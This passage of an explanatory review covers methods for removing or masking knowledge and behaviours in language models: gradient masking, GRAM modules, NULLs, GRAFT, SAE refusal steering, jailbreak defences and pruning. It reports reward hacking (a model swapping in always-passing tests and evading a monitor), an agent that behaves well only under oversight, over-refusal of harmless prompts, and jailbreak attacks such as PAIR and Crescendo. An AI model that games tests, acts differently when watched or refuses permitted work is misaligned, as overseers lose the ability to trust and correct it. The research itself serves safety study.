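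The choice of method made a large difference. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia with the older method, its final loss was about what a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

### How much leaks into the general weights

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They had translated the Spanish stories from the English ones, so they knew the true label of every text and could hide as many labels as they liked.

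Selective Gradient Masking is meant to match the results of data filtering with perfect labels. At every labelling error rate tested, it removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it also left the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish got into the general weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss on Spanish. They then took a model trained with Selective Gradient Masking in which 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

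965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

By this definition, a filtered model's leakage is always 100%, since it learns from every missed text in the ordinary way. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. If the trend continued, missed documents would matter less in a large model. With filtering, Shilov and colleagues expect missed documents to matter more as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so the filter for a larger model has to miss a smaller share of harmful documents.

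The 0.7% leakage figure is probably too favourable. Deleting neurons can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still knows how Spanish works. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the probability of each token after training, but not when they measured leakage. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because most of its words are different, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of medicine.

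The researchers found direct evidence of absorption. When they ran unlabelled Spanish text through the model with no masking, it produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general ones. But the general weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. Gradient size alone therefore can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into the general weights, and the researchers suspect that gradient direction matters too.

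### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The subject to remove was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's automatic classifier and are imperfect, as real labels are, because an article classified as medicine or geography can contain a good deal of biology.

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They express the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means the model is only as good at a subject as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computing power.

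| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalties for the filters are negative in the last column because those models trained on more general text in the time saved on biology. Selective Gradient Masking made general training about 5% less efficient (the paper also gives the figure as 6%).

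As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, their method removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less harm to medicine, with a penalty of 7% compared with 38% for their method. For a developer who wants a medical assistant, the extra biology removed would hardly justify the larger penalty.

They reply that a frontier model learns more from each document, so the few that escape a filter could be enough to teach it something dangerous. That may well be right, but experiments on a model this small can't test it. Making the filter stricter would also discard more harmless data. The paper cites a classifier for hazardous biology that can find 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it would remove over 8% of the training data.

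### A module for each subject

Selective Gradient Masking, as tested, removes one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects that an operator can switch on and off separately. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. For each subject, it adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to the feedforward part of every block. The output of that part is then

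output = E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₖEₖ(x)

Here E₀ is the general part, which is always on, and Eᵢ is the module for subject i. The multiplier mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In GRAM, the labels determine which module runs during training and the operator chooses afterwards, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a learned router.

When the model trains on text about virology, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch (group of texts) on the subject, but the general weights learn from only some of them. Roland and colleagues froze the general weights on 70% of the batches from restricted subjects in a small experiment on children's stories, and on half in a larger experiment on real scientific text.

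Training on general text always updates the general weights. Occasionally it also updates a random module, so that the model learns to work with modules on or off. Without this step, the stories model became noticeably worse at general stories when a module was switched on.

Freezing the general weights more often isolates a subject better but teaches the model less about it. This shows up in a measure called the compute ratio:

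compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this model's loss) / (training steps it needs to reach its own final loss)

The ordinary model trains on all the data. Suppose it trains for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000. The compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. To convert any loss into a number of steps, Roland and colleagues record the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it:

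loss after s steps = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

The constants A, s₀ and α differ between subjects. The ratio is above 1 when a model does better than the ordinary one.

In the stories experiment, always freezing the general weights gave a ratio of 0.88 for topics whose module was on and 0.69 for topics whose module was off. Never freezing them gave 1.04 and 0.89. The gap between on and off was similar in both cases (0.19 and 0.15), so the choice depends mainly on whether a developer cares more about keeping a topic or removing it.

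### How closely GRAM matches filtering

The stories model had 26 million parameters and was trained on 2 million stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one on only the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus one of the topics with modules. The table shows average compute ratios.

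| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| A fully fine-tuned copy for each topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Post-hoc unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic does not mean the removal failed, because a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.78. Stories about aliens use the same simple English as other stories, so a model can learn most of what it needs to predict them from those other stories. In one example, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. GRAM continued the story with a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

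The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The first three are dual-use, meaning the knowledge can help or harm. Lisp stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so a model could not do well on virology papers just by learning how papers are laid out.

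GRAM came close to the five filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, when averaged over five settings (all modules off, or one of the four on). It needed one training run instead of five. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, performance on the module's subject rose steadily and performance on general text did not change.

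Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and producing them all by filtering would take 16 training runs. The model had never trained with all four modules on at once, yet it was as good at virology with all four on as with the virology module alone. The researchers also tried the stories model with up to 20 topics. The gap between kept and removed topics persisted, although removal became slightly less complete as the number of topics grew.

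### LoRA adapters do nearly as well

A simpler method gives much the same result. The developer trains a general model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. LoRA adapters are small matrices added to a model, and Chen and colleagues used them to adapt a model to an SAE. Leaving an adapter out returns the model to its filtered state. The procedure uses no more computing power than one ordinary training run.

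In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters matched GRAM on general text and on the subjects kept and removed. In the stories experiment, they removed topics more thoroughly than GRAM, but the general model was also weaker. Roland and colleagues then built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and built the simpler method's adapters as small groups of neurons. Neither change made much difference, so the results depend mainly on the order of training and on which parameters learn from which data, rather than on the shape of the added part.

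Another practical advantage of adapters is that a developer can train one for a new subject after the general model is finished, as long as the original filter kept that subject out. GRAM's modules have to be built in from the start. But Roland and colleagues point out that their experiment suited adapters, because there was little data on each subject and the model was trained on it only briefly. Adapters may lack the capacity to learn a subject from far more text.

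Roland and colleagues found two differences in GRAM's favour. Switching on all four adapters together made the model worse at every subject, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without this problem. The second difference appeared when the researchers trained models with 400 million parameters and hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM trained on it with every module on and updated all the weights.

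With all the restricted subjects removed, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. A filter that catches only half of the virology papers works poorly, and absorption gives GRAM an advantage in this case. The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.

But in this test, a random half of the labels was missing. Real classifiers tend to miss documents that look unusual, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory trick in slang. Absorption relies on unlabelled text resembling labelled text, so it may work worst on these documents. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among the questions they would like to see studied.

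### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the four-subject experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. At every size, GRAM and the adapters stayed close to a model trained on filtered data. The compute ratio for the removed subjects fell as the models grew, so larger models lost more of what an ordinary model of the same size had learned.

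They suggest this is because a small model improves at virology text mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from general data. A large model already has good English, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself, which requires virology text.

A large model with its virology module removed still predicts virology text better than a small one does. The compute ratio does not reflect this, because it compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with size. The ratio is therefore not evidence that larger models are safer. How much an attacker could do with a model depends on its absolute capability, which none of these experiments measured directly, since they all used the loss on ordinary papers.

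The evidence for the largest models is also thin, because each method was run only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion is too high to fit the trend. At smaller sizes, gradients from general text had mixed into the modules' updates and weakened them, so Roland and colleagues compensated by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the mixing but kept the extra exposure, which they think explains the high result.

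### A removable part for every document

A developer may want to remove a single document, for example because its publisher asks. A separate module for each of millions of documents would be impractical, so the NULLs method in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives each document a sparse mask over a shared pool of neurons.

Researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 feedforward neurons that were always on and 8,000 others, which they call sinks. Each article's title seeded a random number generator that chose which 100 sinks in each layer were on while the model processed the article. Two articles therefore share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in a layer, and each sink is on for about 75,000 articles.

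NULLs relies on interference between articles to keep article-specific facts out of the shared neurons. These neurons are always on and receive unblocked gradients from every article, so updates from other articles tend to overwrite a fact that only one article contains. The article's own sinks face far less interference, so they learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to learn from. A fact that many articles repeat can still be stored in the shared neurons.

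To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the article's mask with that of the most similar other article. They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability it gave the correct answer with those it gave plausible wrong ones. The model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

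The method also worked for a larger unit of text. In a second model, Ghosal and colleagues gave the seven Harry Potter books a single mask of their own. Prompted with the opening words of the first book, the model mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley when the mask was on, but wrote about a city council approving an offer when it was off.

Keeping facts that several sources share is a drawback when those facts are dangerous. If twenty articles describe how a virus spreads, removing one is meant to leave that knowledge in the model. To remove it, a developer would have to treat all of virology as one source before training, much as GRAM does. Ghosal and colleagues leave open what to do about a request that doesn't match any source defined at the start.

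Permanently deleting knowledge of one article without losing knowledge of others is also difficult. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could set an article's sinks to zero for good. But each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool on average, and after 80 deletions about 63% of it would be gone, along with most of the model's knowledge of other articles. Leaving a mask unused avoids this loss but keeps the knowledge in the weights.

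### Giving different users different abilities

GRAM's switches are meant to give different users different versions of one model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that needs advanced virology, while everyone else gets the same model without it. The refund chatbot would run with every module off. Today a company usually has to give a user either its most capable model, with all its knowledge, or one that is worse at everything.

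This use requires the model to be good at the subject while the module is on, which is harder to achieve than removing the subject. The Wikipedia model trained with Selective Gradient Masking was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masking and reserved more neurons, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, while the penalty after deletion remained high at 88%. GRAM lets the general weights learn some of each subject and gives every module far more neurons, which may be why its model nearly matched an ordinary one at virology.

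Anyone who controls the switch can restore the full model, as with the adjustable rank of Rauba and colleagues, so a developer would have to delete the modules before releasing the weights. Removal with both GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking withstood further training much better than post-hoc unlearning did. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring a module that stays in place and raising an alarm when it becomes strongly active. They also used gradient routing to separate two behaviours in a simple game-playing agent.

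All of these are deny-list methods, and the list has to exist before training starts. If a developer later realises that another subject is dangerous, the model has no module for it and the knowledge is spread through the general weights. Even a subject on the list may be impossible to separate. When Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its compressed codes also held enough information to rebuild the digits 5 to 9, which it had never seen. Filtering and routing therefore share the weakness that Barez and colleagues described, that a model may rebuild what it lost from the harmless knowledge it keeps.

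Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot. That takes further training on instructions and conversations, which could put restricted knowledge into the general weights or make those weights depend on the modules. Roland and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Ghosal and colleagues do the same for NULLs. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

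## Can masks restrict conduct as well as knowledge?

Suppose the refund chatbot has learned to talk customers out of refunds that the shop owes them. The fault is a tendency to mislead, and the shop can't fix it by removing knowledge, because the chatbot needs the same refund rules and grammar to help customers. Removing the concept of deceit altogether would leave the model unable to notice when a customer is lying to it, as Dearnaley objected to Casper.

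A tendency also has no obvious forget set. A paper can be identified as virology from its text alone, but whether "this item can't be returned" is a lie depends on the product. Examples of misconduct therefore have to include the situation as well as the words. And someone has to recognise the misconduct to label it, though the cases that matter most may be the ones nobody recognises.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a model needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether it does so. Computer hackers and security researchers need much the same capabilities, so removing these would harm both kinds of work. Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack would be easier to isolate. But once a developer deletes it, the rest of the model may do badly in situations that the deleted part used to handle. The usual remedy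 is a little more training, which could change the model's disposition again.

### Two behaviours in a grid world

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Their agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with two goal squares, called Diamond and Ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either goal or has taken 32 steps. The designers want it to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but they can't always tell which one it reached.

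At the start of each episode, each of the two goals comes under oversight with a fixed probability, such as 5%. If the agent ends at a goal without oversight, the training program records only that it reached one of the two. But the agent can see which goals are overseen, so it could learn to behave well only under oversight.

The agent's network contains two experts and a gate:

output = g × E₁(s) + (1 − g) × E₂(s)

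Here s describes the grid, E₁ is the Diamond expert, E₂ is the Ghost expert, and the gate computes g, a number between 0 and 1. The agent earns the same reward for reaching either goal. If the program detects that the agent reached Diamond, only the Diamond expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to move g towards 1. If it detects that the agent reached Ghost, the Ghost expert learns, and the gate learns to move g towards 0. If it does not detect which goal the agent reached, both experts learn in the ordinary way. After training, the researchers fix g at 1, which switches off the Ghost expert.

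Two simpler methods served as comparisons. One penalised the agent for every observed visit to Ghost and rewarded every other arrival. That agent learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to go there when Ghost was closer and nobody could check. The other method discarded every episode with an unknown outcome, and with less than 40% oversight its agent never learned the best route.

With 5% oversight, the routed agent did about as well as the other two did with six times as much. It had some success even with 1%. The penalised agent behaved well only under oversight, and its scores rose with more oversight largely because the test grids then had more of it too.

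The routed agent almost never headed for Ghost alone, but it still walked into Ghost when that square lay on the shortest path to Diamond. Switching off the Ghost expert removed the attraction to Ghost but did not teach the agent to avoid it. Similarly, removing a chatbot's tendency to mislead customers might not stop it from misleading them when that is the quickest way to close a conversation.

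This task is much easier than most real ones. The two behaviours are distinct, the designers knew both in advance, and either expert can steer the agent by itself. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow. They also note that their method needs the agent to behave coherently after the deletion, which will not always happen.

### Reward hacking in language models

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. Their version, GRAFT, adds two groups of neurons to every block of a trained model, one to keep and one to delete later. A monitor checks each attempt at a task for hacks. Flagged attempts train only the group to be deleted, while all other attempts train both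 groups. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target. It returned both a solution and the code to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the test's rule that each number may appear only once, or solving an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first of these.

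When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped substituting the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model never cheated. With GRAFT, the model substituted the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but hardly cheated in any way after the deletion. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The reduction in cheating depended on the routing, because the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts when the researchers added and deleted the same neurons without it.

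GRAFT also trains the model part of the time with only the neurons that will be kept, on programming problems where it cannot cheat. This addresses the problem Cloud and colleagues raised, because those neurons are trained to work without the others.

The two undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training, presumably because the easy kind kept earning the reward. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT doesn't push a model towards hidden cheating, but it gives little evidence about whether the deletion would remove hidden cheating the model had already learned.

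Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model give some evidence on whether masks can restrict conduct. In one, the model earned extra reward for putting words such as "actually" or "indeed" in its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Across the six tasks, detecting some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the others. But in these tasks Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged hacks when the model ran without the neurons due for deletion, so routing may not account for all of the suppression.

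They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on stronger models' coding sessions, some of which contained hacks. The routed model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it to, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions. This model is much larger than those in the other routing experiments, but copying recorded sessions is an easier setting than reinforcement learning, where the model can discover new hacks.

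### Strengthening refusal

Most of the work on conduct in already trained models concerns refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests by clamping a single SAE feature to a high value. To find the feature, they examined the model's refusal of one request, for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal, and these became the candidates. They raised each candidate in turn, measured how many harmful prompts the model then refused, and chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect.

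The table compares two clamp values against a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages. The two refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several conversation turns, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| | Unchanged model | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
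|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The feature clearly made the model safer, but with side effects that few developers would accept. At the higher value, the model refused two-thirds of harmless prompts and lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. The system prompt stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks and barely lowered scores on the two exams, but it was much less effective against single harmful prompts.

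O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The model got more questions wrong in every subject group and answered C far more often than the other options. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal, accuracy could fall even further, and the model's output included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama produced a similar trade-off, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 78.9% to 60.7%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features they tried lack modularity, meaning that each affects much more than the behaviour it seems to represent.

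A single feature may also control refusal poorly because the signal is spread across many dimensions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that randomly deleting up to about 40% of the entries in dense refusal-steering vectors left most of their effect intact. However, a small set of dimensions, shared by different steering methods, mattered most.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that amplifying refusal is too weak by itself when a harmful request is disguised as an ordinary task, such as a request for help laundering money posed as a question about crowdfunding a film. REINS lets the model begin its answer and finds the features that most support that opening. It then restarts the answer with those features set to zero and adds to the activations of a fixed set of refusal features over the first few tokens.

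In tests on two Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, Ding and colleagues found that earlier SAE methods either failed to produce refusals or seemed safe only because the models' text had broken down. REINS produced many more real refusals and largely preserved the models' general abilities. An optional gate, which applies REINS only to prompts it classifies as risky, further reduced the side effects. But both were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the researchers built the test by revising prompts until the larger model usually complied. The gains may be smaller in a model that already refuses well.

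### A sparse defence against jailbreaks

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, choose features by asking what a jailbreak changes. They take a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, and compare the SAE features on the words the two have in common. Features that shift consistently across many such pairs form the mask. While the model is in use, the method, CC-Delta, adds a fixed amount to each of these features to undo the average shift:

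z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Here m is the mask, Δ is the average difference between the plain request and the jailbroken one, and α is the strength. The method adds the reconstruction error back afterwards. Effective protection often needed tens to hundreds of features, which may be one reason a single feature worked so poorly in Phi-3 Mini.

Assogba and colleagues tested four models against twelve fixed jailbreaks, including seven of types not used to build the method. Their main baseline adds a dense vector, the average difference between ordinary activations, at the same layer. The safety score is 100 minus a measure of how fully the model carries out harmful requests. For the sparse and dense methods, the table gives the best score at settings that lower results by no more than 10 points on any of three tests: general knowledge, following instructions and fluent writing. The other two columns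 show scores for a short prompt reminding the model to be responsible and for OpenAI's moderation service, which screened incoming prompts.

| Model | No defence | Sparse (CC-Delta) | Dense, same layer | Reminder prompt | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
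| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

The sparse method beat the dense one clearly in Llama and Qwen and nearly tied with it in Gemma-2-9B. Against jailbreaks of unfamiliar types it did better in all four models. Yet in Llama the reminder prompt protected better than either, with no real loss on the three tests, and the moderation service scored highest everywhere. (That comparison flatters the service somewhat, because the tests don't count harmless requests that it blocks.)

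The order was similar for PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. PAIR cut Llama's safety score to 17.3 when there was no defence. Under the same 10-point limit, the sparse method raised the score to 32.0, the dense one to 18.3 and the moderation service to 36.0. The sparse method can raise it much further, but only by making the model less useful. At a safety score of 66.7, the average over the three tests had fallen from 84.5 to 71.4.

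The paper's appendix notes that adding 3 to the first feature and subtracting 2 from the second always changes the activation by 3f₁ − 2f₂, whatever the text. The intervention therefore adds one fixed dense vector, which the developer can compute in advance, so the SAE is not needed once the model is in use. The SAE does seem to help in choosing the vector, since the same comparison of shared words gave no useful vector on ordinary activations. But at run time the defence is not sparse, and it acts on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

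People also could not easily check what the chosen features do. Among the 25 top-ranked features in Llama, the first concerned freedom of speech and assembly, which is related to the subject, but others seemed to concern musicians, healthy drinks and Java classes. All 25 activated more weakly when the request was inside a jailbreak, and 19 did not activate at all. Assogba and colleagues infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

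### Pruning for safer conduct

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li et al., 2026) changes the weights permanently. The method collects short safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, then scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations that reach it while the model writes a reply. It chooses which weights to cut by the ratio of their score on unsafe replies to their score on safe ones. It prunes one component at a time, recalculates the scores, and stops once it has removed 3% of the parameters. Searching over several possible orders of cuts gave the best results.

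The table shows the outcome for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Utility is a score out of 10 for general conversation.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference optimisation | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
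| Pruning step by step, with search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. Si and colleagues describe this result as balanced. It is better balanced than the result from circuit breakers, but the long prompt kept slightly more utility and gave no unsafe replies. However, the prompt caused more refusals than pruning and added 775 tokens to every request. It also resisted three of the four jailbreak methods better than pruning did. PAIR, for instance, succeeded on 54.0% of requests against the unchanged model, 21.8% after pruning and 8.33% with the prompt. Unlike the prompt, pruning adds no computation at run time and is stored in the weights.

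Larger models gave a better trade-off. Unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.33% in a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, and from 15.8% to 3.83% in one with 23 billion. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only about 8 percentage points in each, and utility fell by about a point.

The pruned 7-billion-parameter model predicted the text of unsafe prompts as well as the original did, so it apparently still understood them. But it was less likely to write the first token of an unsafe reply and more likely to write phrases such as "I cannot provide". Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. In Cloud and colleagues' terms, pruning seems to have changed the model's disposition and left most of its capability in place. This is roughly what one would expect from scoring weights on whether replies were safe.

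### Is sparse control more local than dense control?

SAE interventions appeal to safety researchers largely because they seem local, meaning that a small internal change should alter one behaviour and leave everything else alone. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by comparing SAE interventions with dense steering. They measured how much each intervention weakened refusal, counting a harmful reply only if it was also coherent. Such a test shows how refusal works inside a model, although a developer would want to strengthen refusal.

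A comparison between SAE and dense interventions has to hold three things equal: the total perturbation, the layer and the subspace. The total perturbation is how much the intervention changes the activations, and a larger change usually affects behaviour more. The layer matters because a dense intervention may look weak only because its perturbation is spread over many layers. If an SAE intervention changes the activations at one layer of a 40-layer model by 20%, a dense intervention with the same total, spread over all 40 layers, changes each by only 0.5%. The subspace matters because an SAE intervention can move activations only along the directions of its chosen features, while a dense vector can point in any direction. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested a dense vector restricted to the directions that the chosen features span.

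In Gemma-2-9B, the SAE method seemed more efficient when the methods were matched only on the total size of the change. It gave coherent harmful replies 7 to 10 percentage points more often than dense steering across all layers. The table compares the methods when they all act at the same layer. The first column gives the size of the change relative to the original activation, and the others give the share of requests that got a coherent harmful reply.

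| Size of change | SAE features | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The SAE method was now the least efficient at every size, and a second automatic judge gave the same result. At the largest size it also harmed general knowledge and mathematics more. Only the gap between 13.5% and 14.2% was too small to be statistically reliable.

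The SAE method also had a large advantage in two other models. The advantage was 30 to 38 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, and apparently larger in Gemma-2-27B than in Gemma-2-9B. But Luo and colleagues compared the method in these two models only with dense steering across all layers, the baseline that had proved misleading in Gemma-2-9B. The advantage might remain in a fair comparison, particularly in Llama, where dense steering across all layers hardly worked at any strength. Assogba and colleagues, who applied sparse and dense steering at the same layer, also found sparse steering clearly better in Llama and nearly level with dense steering in Gemma-2-9B, although they were strengthening safe conduct and chose their features differently.

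Incoherent text is another source of error. The strongest SAE intervention in Gemma-2-9B left only 31% of replies coherent, and the safety classifier labelled some of the incoherent ones unsafe. A person read 30 of these, and all were nonsense. In Gemma-2-2B, the automatic coherence check was not enough to prevent this error. With one SAE setting, the first judge counted 47.7% of replies as coherent and harmful, while the second, which checks whether a reply carries out the request, counted 0.8%. The model's performance on mathematics had also collapsed.

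The same error can make a defence look good, because incoherent output rarely helps anyone do harm. At its strongest setting, CC-Delta scored 98.9 for safety in Gemma-2-9B and zero for fluency. The failure in Gemma-2-2B is also a problem for the wider case for SAE filters, since many of the experiments on blocking dangerous knowledge used that model.

Luo and colleagues also tested how local the control is. No single feature weakened refusal on more than 4% of requests. A useful effect took hundreds of features, out of a dictionary of about 16,000, and the researchers found mostly the same features whichever prompts they used. So refusal in Gemma-2-9B has a large but fairly stable set of features. Switching off 1,600 features chosen at random hardly affected refusal or general knowledge, but it cut accuracy in mathematics from about 70% to 38%, which a developer who checked only general knowledge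 would have missed.

Luo and colleagues also reversed the intervention and strengthened refusal, as a developer would. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B complied with 91% of the harmful requests in this test. Dense steering reduced that to 30% and lowered the model's mathematics score by about 3 percentage points. Amplifying SAE features to reach the same level of safety lowered the score by about 19 points. This agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini. Luo and colleagues suggest that sparse features suit removing a behaviour and dense steering suits adding one, but their same-layer comparison in Gemma-2-9B favours dense steering for both.

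## Is a masked ability gone or only hidden while the weights stay fixed?

Suppose the shop has put a mask on its chatbot, and the chatbot now fails a virology exam. Saying that the ability is gone could mean any of three things:

- The model does not show the ability when someone asks in the ordinary way. Benchmark accuracy tests this.
- The model's activations no longer carry the information. Probes test this by training a simple classifier to read the answer from the activations.
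- No input brings the ability back. Adversarial prompting tests this by searching for prompts that make the model show it.

The first two claims can be true while the third is false, because a differently worded question produces different activations. The third can also be true while the second is false, if the activations hold information that never affects the output. The third claim matters most for a shop whose customers can only type to the model. Leftover information is more worrying if someone else can obtain the weights.

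### What a failed exam can hide

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. If a model scores about 58% before masking, part of that score may therefore come from such shortcuts, and a fall to 30% may partly reflect the loss of those shortcuts. To reduce the effect of shortcuts, the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options.

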